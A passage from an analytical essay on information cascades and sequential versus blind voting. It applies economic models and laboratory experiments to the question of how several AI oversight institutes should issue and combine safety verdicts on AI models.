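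This mistake can cancel the benefit of graded verdicts. In the table, five bodies publish their estimates of the probability of danger. The first two get reassuring results and the other three get worrying ones. A body that reasons correctly combines its own result with only the latest published estimate, because that estimate already includes the earlier results. A naive body multiplies in all the earlier estimates as if they were independent.

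| Body | Own result | Correct estimate of danger | Naive estimate of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reassuring | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | reassuring | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 3 | worrying | 30% | 15.5% |
| 4 | worrying | 50% | 3.3% |
| 5 | worrying | 70% | 0.1% |

Eyster and Rabin simulated a setting that should be ideal for learning. Private evidence ranged from nearly worthless to nearly conclusive, and every judge announced an exact probability. By the tenth judge, 11% of naive judges were at least 95% sure of the wrong answer, compared with 0.2% of judges who reasoned correctly. Later naive judges in these sequences became completely certain of the wrong answer. In any setting, a judge who starts from even odds and reasons correctly will be 99% sure of something false at most about 1% of the time.

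If extreme errors are harmful enough, naive judges would do better on average without seeing anyone else's estimate. Judges who reason correctly can't do worse on average by seeing others' estimates, since they can always ignore them.

Naive herds are also harder to break. After fifty passes in the basic model, a body that reasons correctly needs two published worrying results to return to a 50% probability of danger, but a naive body would need about fifty. Eyster and Rabin found that if a long line of naive judges all report between 90% and 99% confidence, they are probably wrong. Their double counting should have pushed them to near certainty, so the later judges' own evidence must have pointed the other way.

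Judges can also discount earlier verdicts too much. *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) studies a sequence of judges in which some see earlier decisions and others do not, and nobody knows which are which. If judges have a roughly correct idea of how many decided alone, they learn the truth in the long run. If they overestimate this number, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they underestimate it, they give long runs of agreement so little weight that a few contrary decisions can change their minds, and they never settle. Oversight bodies could reduce both errors by stating in their reports which other verdicts they had seen.

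Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that their naive judges are an extreme simplification. Professional evaluators, unlike a diner looking at a crowded restaurant, can also ask colleagues elsewhere what a verdict was based on. But Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) consider it unrealistic to expect people to discount repeated information fully. Ministers or journalists who count verdicts are probably more prone than evaluators to treating repeated information as new.

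### When testing costs money

If tests cost money, bodies can stop paying for them even before a cascade would normally start. In the five-body example, once the first body passes the model, the second has no reason to test. A worrying result would only make passing and flagging equally good choices, so the second body does just as well by passing the model without a test. As Bikhchandani and colleagues show, even a tiny cost is enough to make every later body copy the first verdict. All five verdicts would then rest on one test and be right 70% of the time, instead of the 81.9% that the fifth body reaches when testing is free.

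A cautious body has more reason to test. In the earlier example where a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, testing after one pass would reduce the second body's expected loss by about a quarter of the loss from a false alarm. The body should therefore test if testing costs less than that. After two passes, a test can no longer change the verdict, so it has no value.

The cost of testing also limits the benefits of graded verdicts and unbounded evidence. As the public belief approaches the truth, each further test adds less, until it is worth less than it costs. Bikhchandani and colleagues review several models with this result, in which judges are certain to learn the truth only if some of them can always get new evidence at almost no cost.

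Copying is even worse if bodies hear of earlier verdicts through unreliable channels. Suppose the second body hears a rumour of the first verdict, and such rumours are right 95% of the time. If it follows the rumour, it will be right 68% of the time, slightly less than the 70% it could achieve with its own test. Copying would still save money if a test cost more than 2% of the harm from a wrong verdict.

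Real oversight bodies have other reasons to test. Their governments fund them to do it, and they may learn things that help them with later models, so they are unlikely to stop altogether. A more plausible risk is that they will run quick, standard tests on models that others have passed and save their most expensive work for models nobody has judged yet. Each choice would be sensible for the body that makes it, but later verdicts would then rest on weaker evidence than earlier ones.

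### When bodies choose when to announce

The models so far fix the order of verdicts, but an oversight body can often decide for itself when to announce. If it waits, it can learn from bodies that announce earlier, which get no information in return. In the basic example, a body that announces alone is right 70% of the time, and one that waits for two others is right 78% of the time. It should wait if the harm from the delay is less than 8% of the harm from a wrong verdict. Delay can do a lot of harm, though, because a warning is much less useful once the AI model is on the market.

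The body with the best tests has the least to gain from waiting. In the three-body example, the strongest is right 90% of the time whether it goes first or last, while the other two can raise their accuracy from 70% to 90% by waiting for its verdict. If the bodies chose their own order, they would therefore probably choose the one that reveals the least evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1997 model by Zhang in which judges know their own accuracy but not that of others. Everyone waits until the most accurate judge acts, and the rest then copy immediately. The chance to copy also gives bodies a reason to invest less in testing, since a body known to have weak tests can more easily let others go first.

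In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) show how waiting can become a problem even when nobody is better informed than anyone else. In their model, some firms get an opportunity to invest, and more firms get one when conditions are good, so having an opportunity is a good sign. If all these firms invested immediately, their number would reveal the state of the economy, so each firm would do better to wait briefly and see. If they all waited, nobody would learn anything, so each would do better to invest now. In equilibrium, each firm therefore chooses its timing partly at random, and firms delay too much.

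Adding firms doesn't solve this problem. Chamley and Gale found that, beyond a certain number, extra firms only increase the number that wait, and the flow of information stays the same. A period of low investment eventually ends in either a surge or a collapse. The parallel with oversight is loose, because a firm in this model chooses only whether and when to invest, while an oversight body can announce either a pass or a flag. But the result suggests that new safety institutes may add less evidence than their number implies if each can wait for the others.

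Several matching verdicts in quick succession are not proof of a cascade. Gul and Lundholm showed this in 1995 with a model in which judges choose when to act and their decisions fully reveal what they believe. No information is lost, so there are no cascades, but the decisions are still similar because later judges learn from earlier ones. The last two decisions also come close together in time, though any earlier ones do not. If oversight bodies published detailed risk estimates, a cluster of similar verdicts could therefore mean that they had learned from each other's evidence without ignoring their own.

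## What a blind first stage changes, in theory

During a blind first stage, the bodies can't copy each other's verdicts or gain by waiting for them. But someone still has to turn the separate verdicts into advice that a government or company can use. The bodies can count their verdicts, revise them after a discussion, or combine the underlying test results. Alternatively, only some of the bodies can work blind, with the rest following in turn. The table compares these procedures in the five-body example, where each body is right 70% of the time.

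| Procedure | Accuracy of the final verdict | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| All five in sequence | 81.9% | up to three bodies' results |
| Five blind verdicts, counted | 83.7% | the strength of each body's evidence |
| Five blind verdicts, then discussion and revision | 83.7% | the original split, and some of the strength of the evidence |
| Five blind assessments, then pooled evidence | 83.7% | nothing, if the bodies disclose everything |
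| Three blind verdicts, then two in sequence | 83.7% | up to two bodies' results |

The four procedures with a blind stage are equally accurate in this example only because all the results are equally strong. When some results are stronger than others, the choice of procedure matters more.

### Counting, revising and pooling

A majority count of blind verdicts gives flags and passes equal weight, which can be a serious mistake if a test's two error rates differ widely. Suppose five bodies each run the test from the earlier example, which catches 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. A majority of the five would miss 32% of dangerous models. If two flags were enough to hold up a release, the bodies would miss 9%, and false alarms would rise from 0.1% to 2.3%. A group that plans to count verdicts should therefore first work out how many flags are enough to hold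 up a release.

If the bodies revise their verdicts after seeing the count, each can benefit from the others' work. In the five-body example, the minority should always switch to the majority's side, which makes each body's final verdict right 83.7% of the time instead of 70%. But the revised verdicts are then always unanimous. The bodies would need to publish both rounds, because an outsider who sees only the second can't tell whether the first was a five-to-nothing vote, which justifies 98.6% confidence, or a three-to-two vote, which justifies 70%.

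Revision can also go wrong when bodies don't know how good each other's evidence is. Suppose three bodies each have an accuracy of either 70% or 90%, with equal probability, and each knows only its own. One with 90% accuracy flags the model, and two with 70% accuracy pass it. When they open the verdicts, the first body has to treat each of the others as 80% accurate. Together, the two passes then favour safety by a likelihood ratio of 16, while its own result favours danger by a ratio of 9, so it changes its verdict and all three pass the model. If they had shared their accuracies as well as their verdicts, they would have put the probability of danger at 62% and flagged the model.

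More rounds of one-word verdicts wouldn't help these three bodies, because none of them has a reason to change its verdict again. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the same problem in models where people act repeatedly. Someone's evidence may still be informative but too weak to change their choice between a few options, so others never learn of it. If people exchange exact estimates instead, they can reach the belief they would have held if all the evidence had been public.

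It also matters who listens to whom during the discussion. One of the models in the survey has a "royal family", a small group that everyone watches but that doesn't watch everyone else. If the royal family's evidence is misleading, the whole population can settle on the wrong answer. A discussion could fail in the same way if smaller institutes read the reports of the two or three best-known ones, but the best-known ones don't read theirs.

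Pooling the evidence avoids these losses and exposes any tests the bodies had in common. The main obstacle is that evaluators' contracts are usually confidential. A less obvious problem is that once everyone has read the same file, their judgments of it are no longer independent, and a persuasive misreading can spread to the whole group. Recording a verdict before the files are shared preserves each body's own reading.

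### Three blind verdicts, then two in sequence

Bodies can also work partly blind. Suppose three of the five give blind verdicts, and the other two then announce in turn. If the first three agree, the fourth and fifth copy them whatever their own tests show. This doesn't change the final verdict, because two contrary results could not outvote three. If the first three split two to one, the fourth body follows its own result. The fifth then copies the majority if the count is three to one, and follows its own result if the count is two to two. The fifth verdict therefore always matches the majority of all five results, so it is right 83.7% of the time, as often as a majority of five blind verdicts.

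On average, 3.9 of the five bodies' verdicts depend on their own tests. If the later bodies skipped tests that could not change their verdicts, the group would get the accuracy of five tests by running about four.

But outsiders still learn less than they would from five blind verdicts. All five verdicts agree 37% of the time, compared with 17% when all five bodies work blind, but this agreement is weaker evidence.

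| Final count | Justified confidence, all in sequence | Justified confidence, three blind then two in sequence | Justified confidence, all blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 84.5% | 92.7% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A mixed procedure therefore needs a label on each verdict that states whether the body gave it blind.

Later bodies sometimes reveal more of their own information when they aren't told each verdict from the blind stage. Bikhchandani and colleagues model a firm in which three employees' recommendations reach their supervisor as a single overall "adopt" or "reject". Because the supervisor can't tell a unanimous vote from a narrow one, she may rely on her own information instead of copying, and the firm's top managers then learn something from her too. Similarly, a fourth body with 80% accuracy would ignore its own worrying result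 if it knew that three blind bodies had all passed an AI model, but would flag the model if it knew only that most of them had passed it.

### How many bodies should decide alone

With more bodies, a blind group of three is no longer enough to match a fully blind vote. If nine bodies judge a model, the last verdict is right 84.0% of the time when all nine announce in sequence, 86.8% when the first three work blind, and 89.0% when the first five do. With seven blind bodies, accuracy reaches 90.1%, the same as with nine. The last two bodies of any odd-numbered group can announce in sequence without reducing accuracy, because they copy only when the lead is too large for them to overturn.

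Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied the general problem of forcing some people to decide early so that others can learn from them. He considered the problem for both a social planner and a firm selling a product, and suggested that firms may use promotions to overcome herding. For example, a discount for early customers gets some people to choose before there is a crowd to follow. The published version (2002) calls these people "guinea pigs".

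Others learn from the guinea pigs' choices, but the guinea pigs themselves have to decide without that help. In the five-body example, each would be right only 70% of the time. A customer who has bought a bad product can't go back and follow the crowd, but an oversight body can revise its blind verdict once it has seen the others.

In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2018) spread independent judges along the whole sequence. With probability *c*/*t*, where *c* is a constant, the judge at position *t* ignores the earlier verdicts and follows only her own evidence. The other judges know these probabilities but not which judges acted alone. The chance of a wrong verdict then falls in proportion to 1/*t*, and no other choice of probabilities makes it fall faster. Without the independent judges, it would level off at 15.5% in the setting of the five-body example.

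The independent judges act as a check on the herd, because 70% of them will contradict it if it is wrong and only 30% will if it is right. After enough of them have spoken, the number of dissenters shows whether the herd is right. But each independent judge is also wrong 30% of the time, so the error rate can approach zero only if they become rarer later in the sequence. If they become rare too quickly, there will be only finitely many of them, and a wrong herd may never end.

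At 70% accuracy, the paper's formula gives a value of about 24 for *c*, so the first 23 judges would all decide alone. The hundredth judge would have a 24% chance of deciding alone. The thousandth judge's verdict would be wrong about 0.7% of the time. The formula gives the best schedule for very long sequences, so it doesn't determine how five or nine bodies should work. Still, a schedule that starts with 23 independent judges gives little reason to let a handful of institutes copy each other.

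Peres and colleagues conclude that the best number of independent judges grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, and they note that related work on "guinea pigs" (people made to decide without seeing others' choices) has the same result. A large group can therefore let most of its members follow the earlier judges, but there may never be enough AI oversight bodies for this to matter.

### Panels that vote on one joint decision

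All these calculations assume that each body cares only about its own verdict. Some panels instead vote on a single joint decision, as the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees do, now simultaneously. Members of such a panel have a reason to use their own evidence even when they vote in turn. *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) shows that blind voting may then change nothing.

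Suppose the five bodies form a panel that flags or passes an AI model by majority vote. The third member has seen two passes and has a worrying result of her own. In the cascade model, she would put the probability of danger at 30% and vote to pass. But in a panel, her vote can change the outcome only if the last two members both flag. If they vote on their own results, two flags would mean three worrying results against two reassuring ones, which puts the probability of danger at 70%. She should therefore vote to flag, so her vote reveals her result.

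Whether or not a member has seen earlier votes, her vote matters only if the other four are split evenly, so she votes as if they were. Voting is in equilibrium when no member can do better by changing only her own behaviour. Dekel and Piccione prove that if equally well-informed members choose between two options, any simultaneous equilibrium in which they all base their votes on their evidence, using the same rule, is also an equilibrium for every possible order of voting.

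But a sequential vote can have other equilibria. Dekel and Piccione cite work by Fey and by Wit, who found one in which members follow their own evidence until one side leads by two votes, and then everyone votes for the leading side. If the first two members vote to pass the model and the third expects the last two to pass it regardless, her vote can't change the outcome, so she loses nothing by passing it as well. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium a real panel would reach, but a blind vote at least rules out this one, because members can't see the count.

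The equivalence also fails fairly easily. If some members are better informed than others, it matters who cast the earlier votes as well as how many there were. With more than two options, early votes can narrow the choice for later voters. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite Battaglini, who showed that when voters can abstain and voting has even a small cost, simultaneous and sequential votes never have the same equilibrium outcomes, and that in large groups the sequential vote makes worse use of the evidence.

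### Voting against one's own evidence

A simultaneous vote doesn't guarantee that members will vote on what they found. Suppose a single flag from any of the five members blocks a release. A member's flag then matters only if the other four all pass the model. If those four vote on their own results, their passes mean that they all had good results. Four good results and her one worrying result imply a 7.3% probability of danger, so she should pass the model even if she considers a missed danger nine times as bad as a false alarm.

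If every member reasons this way, a pass no longer means that the tests went well. Dekel and Piccione examine panels in which everyone wants the same outcome and there are only two kinds of result. As long as nobody deliberately votes the opposite of what they found, such a panel does best if some members follow their own results and the rest vote the same way whatever they find. In the example with a single-flag veto and equally bad mistakes, at most two members would use their evidence, and the panel would be right only 70% of the time. If a missed danger were nine times as bad as a false alarm, four members would use their evidence.

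Blind voting neither causes nor solves this problem. Dekel and Piccione prove that when a decision needs unanimous support, the order of voting makes essentially no difference, even if some members are better informed than others. A voting rule that suits the evidence does help, because if the panel requires the right number of flags, all members can vote on their own results.

A professional evaluator seems unlikely to suppress a worrying result because of a calculation like this one. They might more plausibly do so on the looser assumption that if the problem were real, one of the other four would surely have found it too.

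### Momentum and the wish to be on the winning side

In American presidential primaries, candidates who win early states often gain momentum in later ones. Dekel and Piccione doubt that information cascades explain this, since voters who care only about who wins could ignore the earlier results. In *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting*, Callander (2007) assumes that voters want the better candidate to win but also want to have voted for the winner. He finds an equilibrium in which a bandwagon is certain to start, though it may start later than a cascade, which begins after the first one or two favourable votes.

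The two papers differ in whether they assume voters have this second motive. Someone who cares only about the outcome can vote as if the others were evenly split, because in any other case her vote changes nothing. Someone who also wants to be on the winning side cares how she votes even when she can't change the outcome, and the earlier votes are her best clue to who will win.

Callander (2002) says in his thesis, *Voting and Electoral Competition*, that momentum arises only if voters wish to be on the winning side. That is probably too strong. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Ali and Kartik in which voters care only about electing the better candidate but can still, in equilibrium, follow any two-vote lead. Momentum can therefore arise without a wish to win, but then it isn't the only equilibrium.

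Callander also finds that simultaneous voting is better in tight races, while sequential voting is better in lopsided ones because bandwagons occur. If this carries over to oversight, blind assessment is most useful for models close to the line between safe and dangerous. For a model clearly on one side, a bandwagon would probably lead later bodies to the right verdict.

A blind vote doesn't remove the wish to be on the winning side. *Majority rule when voters like to win* (Callander, 2008) models simultaneous voting by people with this wish, and the model has several equilibria. Most of them make poor use of the voters' information, and in some the group uses it to select the worse candidate. Oversight bodies that fear being the only one to flag a model could have the same problem. If they all expect the others to pass a famous company's new model, they may all pass it without having seen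 any verdicts.

The voting models would become more relevant to AI oversight if a network of institutes started to issue joint verdicts.

### The case for letting bodies follow each other

A blind verdict is often less accurate than one that takes earlier verdicts into account. In the five-body sequence, verdicts are right 75.7% of the time on average, compared with 70% for blind verdicts. The advantage of blind assessment comes entirely from combining the verdicts afterwards. A government that relied only on its own institute would do better if that institute had seen the others' verdicts.

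This is especially true of institutes with weak tests. In the earlier example with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 70%, the weaker bodies each raise their accuracy by 20 points if they follow the strongest. A simple majority of the three blind verdicts would be right 86.8% of the time, less often than the strongest body alone. A new institute with few staff might reasonably decide that it can contribute most by reading a stronger institute's report carefully.

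Dekel and Piccione find that when panel members share the same goal, it can be best for the better-informed to vote first. In a sequence of separate verdicts, the opposite order keeps the most evidence. They note that Ottaviani and Sørensen also reached the opposite answer, for experts who care about appearing well informed and not about the outcome. Dekel and Piccione doubt that any general rule about the best order exists, because exceptions to their own result are easy to construct. A blind first stage removes the need to choose an order, but the bodies still have to decide how much weight each verdict deserves.

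Blind bodies may also duplicate each other's work. Five teams that can't talk to each other may all spend their short time with a model on the same well-known dangers. They could agree beforehand, without revealing any results, that one will test for help with biological weapons and another for help with cyberattacks. But then only one body would test each danger, leaving no independent verdicts to compare. Assigning two or three blind teams to each major danger might be a sensible compromise.

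A more serious loss is that bodies cannot follow up on each other's findings. If one body discovers that a model can complete the first half of an attack, a second body that knew this could work on the other half. When both work blind, they may stop at the same point and each report a partial failure.

Dekel and Piccione give an example where sequential voting does better for a related reason. Three people vote by majority on a proposal, and any of them might discover a flaw that should rule it out. In their sequential procedure, the first voter votes against the proposal only if she has found such a flaw. If she does, the other two also vote against it. In a simultaneous vote, they can't react to her warning and may outvote her. An oversight body with proof of danger could be outvoted in the same way if the final decision depended only on a count of verdicts.

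Blind assessment can also take longer, since the bodies can't open their verdicts until the slowest has finished. The delay is small if they start together, but it could be long if one gets access weeks after the others.

Most of these objections apply to procedures that end with the blind verdicts. If the bodies compare their findings after recording their verdicts, the weaker ones can still defer to the stronger, and any of them can still follow up on a worrying result. This second round of work takes time and requires continued access to the model.

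### Errors that blind bodies share

Blind assessment prevents copying, but it can't make the evidence independent. Suppose that half the time, all five bodies unknowingly draw the same evidence, for example because they use the same test and it fails in the same way for all of them. Their five verdicts are then no more informative than one, and the majority is right 70% of the time. In the other half of cases, the evidence is independent and the majority is right 83.7% of the time. Overall, the majority's accuracy falls to 76.8%.

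The effect on unanimous verdicts is much larger. Five matching blind verdicts now justify only 74% confidence, down from 98.6%. That is less than the 84.5% justified by five matching sequential verdicts based on independent evidence. Even if the bodies shared evidence only 10% of the time, unanimity would justify no more than 87% confidence.

In this example, a four-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous one. If four bodies pass the model and one flags it, they can't all have drawn the same evidence, so we can be 92.7% confident that the majority is right. In practice, evidence usually overlaps only in part, and a split wouldn't prove that the rest was independent. But a lone dissent can still be reassuring, because it shows that the tests could give different results.

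To reduce shared error, bodies could use different software, experts or methods of drawing out a model's capabilities. This conflicts somewhat with efforts to standardise evaluations, which make results easier to compare but also make bodies more likely to commit the same errors. A blind stage at least makes overlap between the bodies' tests easier to see, if each body records which tests it ran.

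### Keeping the verdicts blind

To keep the first stage blind, each body has to commit to its verdict before it learns any other. It could leave a sealed record with a neutral party, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. As well as the verdict, the record should give an estimate of the risk, the main results and the tests behind them, so that the bodies can later pool their evidence and check for shared errors.

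The bodies also need a common deadline. If one body may report a week late, it can read the others' verdicts first, which gives all of them a reason to be late. An exception for emergencies seems unavoidable, because a team that finds an immediate danger shouldn't wait until the deadline to report it. The team could warn the developer and its own government right away without telling the other bodies.

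The damage from a leak depends on how many verdicts get out and whose they are. In the five-body example, one leaked verdict does no harm, but if two matching verdicts leak, the other three bodies will copy them and the blind stage achieves nothing. A single leaked verdict has the same effect if it comes from a body with slightly better tests than the rest, so the most respected institutes have the most reason to keep their verdicts secret.

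Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar condition in a model by Khanna and Slezak, who compare two ways for a firm to collect advice from its employees. When employees announce their recommendations to each other in turn, they put less effort into investigating and tend to copy earlier recommendations. Having each employee report separately to a manager works better, provided that the firm can easily stop them from talking to each other. Allied governments that routinely share findings may find this difficult.

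The developer deals with all the bodies, so it can also reveal one body's results to the others. If it patches a weakness partway through the assessment, the other bodies can guess that someone has found a problem. All the bodies should therefore test the same version of the model, and the developer should hold back any repairs until the last verdict is in.

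## Controlled experiments on judging in sequence

In most laboratory experiments on cascades, a participant's private evidence is the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1997, and many later ones are variations on it.

### The urn experiment

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, ran a version with two urns, one holding six blue balls and three red, and the other three blue and six red. One participant rolls a die to choose an urn, keeps the choice secret, and takes no further part. Each of the others privately sees the colour of one ball from that urn. They then guess the urn one at a time, in random order, and every guess appears on everyone's screen. At the end they learn the answer and get $1 for a right guess or 10 cents for a wrong one.

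The ball stands for private evidence that is right two-thirds of the time, and the guess stands for a verdict. After two guesses for the mostly blue urn, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1, so a third person should guess blue even if she has drawn a red ball. If people follow their own ball when the evidence is balanced, one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn.

Anderson and Holt used the same odds with groups of six and paid for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Goeree and colleagues counted cascades in 45 of these rounds. A cascade lasted to the final guess in 64% of them, and at least one formed and then collapsed in 27%. People went against the cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it. So guesses made during a cascade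 still carried some information, contrary to the basic model.

A run of matching guesses doesn't prove that people reasoned their way to it. Someone who trusts only her own ball makes the same guess as a perfect reasoner whenever the ball agrees with the earlier guesses or the earlier guesses cancel out. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two using the remaining cases, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than Bayes' rule did.

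### Cascades that break and form again

Six guesses are too few to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues therefore ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, with about 380 students from two Californian universities. In some sessions they weakened the evidence by using urns with five balls of one colour and four of the other, so a drawn ball matched the urn's majority colour only 56% of the time.

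| Accuracy of one ball | People per sequence | Sequences | First cascade lasted to the end | Average number of cascades | Average number of people who followed a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 4% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0% | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 13% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 13% | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Somebody broke the first cascade in 92% of sequences, although in theory nearly every sequence should have had exactly one cascade, lasting to the end. The person who broke a cascade held a ball that contradicted it 84% of the time, so a break gave later participants useful information. About three-quarters of the people who guessed immediately after a break followed their own ball.

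Breaks tended to help. When a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time, whereas the cascade after a broken wrong one was correct more than 21% of the time. This is what the paper's title means by self-correcting, but the term somewhat overstates the effect, because nearly four in five broken wrong cascades formed again on the same wrong urn.

Goeree and colleagues explain the breaks with a model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. If a person believes that urn A is the right one with probability π, she guesses A with probability

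1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π)))

where λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At λ = 0 she guesses at random, and at very high values she reasons perfectly. With λ = 5, someone who is 70% sure of urn A guesses it 88% of the time, and someone who is 95% sure guesses it 99% of the time. A person whose ball contradicts the cascade is less sure of the popular answer, so she is more likely to depart from it. Everyone in the model knows this and treats each guess as slightly informative. The public belief therefore never stops moving, and in an endless sequence it reaches the truth.

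The result depends heavily on how good the evidence is. In a single extra session, Goeree and colleagues used balls that indicated the correct urn 75% of the time, and in 28 of 30 sequences of 20 people the first cascade lasted to the end. The five-body example assumes an accuracy of 70%, which lies between the urns where cascades usually broke and the urns where they almost never did. Competent oversight bodies may therefore not break their cascades as students with weak evidence did. A wrong cascade would also have far fewer chances to be corrected among five or ten bodies than among 40 students.

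### Do people follow others as often as they should?

Most of the breaks came from people who trusted their own ball when the earlier guesses should have outweighed it. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, checked how common this is by pooling 13 experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. For each situation, he used the data to estimate how often a person would have been right to contradict her own evidence. This estimate accounts for earlier participants' mistakes, so distrusting a bad guesser doesn't count as an error.

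He found that when people would have done better to follow others, they usually did not. The average participant contradicted her own evidence only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. A person who wants to be right as often as possible should contradict her own evidence whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right.

This finding was partly a statistical artefact. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, point out that Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the balls from the draws that happened to occur, although the participants knew the true figure from the instructions. In a rare situation with only a dozen or so observations, luck can make following the crowd look like the right choice when people had no reason to do so. To measure the problem, they applied both methods to the calculated choices of model players who had correct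 expectations and made few mistakes. When following others was the better choice, these players did so 88% of the time, but Weizsäcker's method put the figure at only 61%.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

| When following others was the better choice | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
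|---|---|---|
| People followed others | 44% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Odds against her own evidence at which the average person switched | about 2 to 1 | about 1.6 to 1 |

The bias remains after the correction, but it costs people little. They earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid in cases where they should have followed others, and 93% where they should have followed their own evidence. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention their own later experiment, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared. People seem to lean towards their own evidence, though less than economists thought in 2010.

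These thresholds help to explain why cascades broke so often when the balls were weak evidence. If balls are right 56% of the time, a person who sees two matching guesses and then draws the other colour faces odds of only 1.25 to 1 against her own ball, even if both earlier guessers followed theirs. The average person needs higher odds than that to switch. If balls are right 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and most people follow the earlier guesses.

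### Who gains when a judge trusts her own evidence too much

A judge who overrates her own evidence helps later judges but is wrong more often herself. In the five-body example, suppose that the first two bodies have passed the model and that the third, after a worrying result, flags it one time in four, roughly the rate among Anderson and Holt's participants. If the third body flags the model, the fourth relies on its own tests again. If the third passes it, the public belief in danger still falls slightly, from 15.5% to 14.1%, because a body with a worrying result might have flagged it.

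If the third body always followed its own result, the fifth verdict would be right 83.7% of the time instead of 81.9%, the same as after a blind stage of three. But the third body would be right only 70% of the time instead of 78.4%, and the fourth would gain nothing. With five bodies, the third would therefore lose more accuracy than the later ones gain, though the total gain grows with the number of later bodies. Outsiders would benefit even with five bodies, because five matching verdicts would justify 92.7% confidence instead of 84.5%. A blind first stage provides the same information without relying on any body to ignore earlier verdicts.

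### Long runs persuade people more than they should

If people give too much weight to their own evidence, someone who decides late and has better evidence should easily break a cascade. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010), in *Fragility of information cascades*, tested this in an experiment with 1,440 decisions. They gave some participants more accurate private evidence than the rest, accurate enough that those participants should have trusted it over a cascade.

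When this better evidence contradicted the cascade, these participants broke it only a third of the time, and 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. Participants' reported confidence in the popular answer also rose with every further guess in its favour, although in the basic model it should have stayed the same.

If people sometimes break cascades, each person who doesn't adds weak evidence that the cascade is right, so confidence can reasonably grow, but it should grow slowly. In the five-body example, if each body with a worrying result flags one time in four, three further passes reduce the probability of danger only from 15.5% to 11.5%. A well-informed participant who abandons their own judgment after five matching guesses is probably counting repeated information as new, the mistake that Eyster and Rabin modelled.

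The two biases can coexist because people give too little weight to one or two earlier verdicts and too much to a long run of them. This is a problem for oversight because the body most likely to correct a mistaken run of passes is a well-equipped one that reports late, and by then the run may be long enough that the body discounts its own results.

Professional experience may help people judge in sequence. In *Information Cascades*, Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) compared traders from the Chicago Board of Trade with students in a cascade experiment of more than 1,500 decisions. The traders were better at judging the quality of the information in earlier choices, and they behaved the same whether the task involved winning money or avoiding losses. But traders interpret other people's decisions as part of their job, and staff who test AI models may have had little practice at it.

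### Paying for agreement, for a correct majority or for evidence

In the basic experiment, each person earns money for her own correct guess. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, varied what they paid people for. With the usual payment, they found the usual cascades. By Goeree and colleagues' count, 62% of the 89 ten-person sequences had a cascade that lasted to the end.

When Hung and Plott instead paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades became much rarer. This fits the theory of panels that vote on a joint decision. In a third arrangement, people earned more for matching the majority than for being right, and cascades were again common. With this arrangement, Hung and Plott had in mind proceedings where people have an incentive to make their reports agree with others'.

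Oversight bodies probably face a mixture of the incentives that the three payment schemes created, and no outsider knows the proportions. But governments have some choice over these incentives. If they judged their institutes by whether the group of bodies reached the right answer, an institute that published a lone flag in good faith would have less to fear from being wrong.

In theory, charging for private evidence should make cascades worse, since only the first person should buy any. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, let participants in groups of six decide whether to pay a small price for their private evidence. Participants bought far more than the theory predicts, though they bought less once a cascade was under way.

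Kübler and Weizsäcker attribute the extra purchases to short chains of reasoning. A participant may realise that an earlier guess reflects evidence but be unsure how carefully the guesser considered the guesses before it. People trust reasoning less the more steps it needs, so they buy their own evidence. The extra purchases are mildly good news for oversight, but the decline in purchases during a cascade fits the worry that later bodies will test less thoroughly.

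Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey compared sequential and simultaneous voting in *Efficiency, Equity, and Timing of Voting Mechanisms* (2007). Groups voted on a joint decision, and each member could pay to vote or abstain. Sequential voting combined the members' information better and in some settings was more efficient overall, but it was less fair because early voters bore more of the cost. This is the clearest laboratory result in favour of letting people see earlier votes. Because it comes from groups making one shared decision with a cost to vote, it is weak evidence about separate institutes that each issue their own verdict.

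### Expert reviewers who see each other's scores

Coloured balls leave little room for judgment, and few participants in these experiments were experts. Scientific peer review is closer to the work of an oversight body, because specialists read complicated material and often disagree about it. Reviewers also commonly write their assessments separately before they discuss them.

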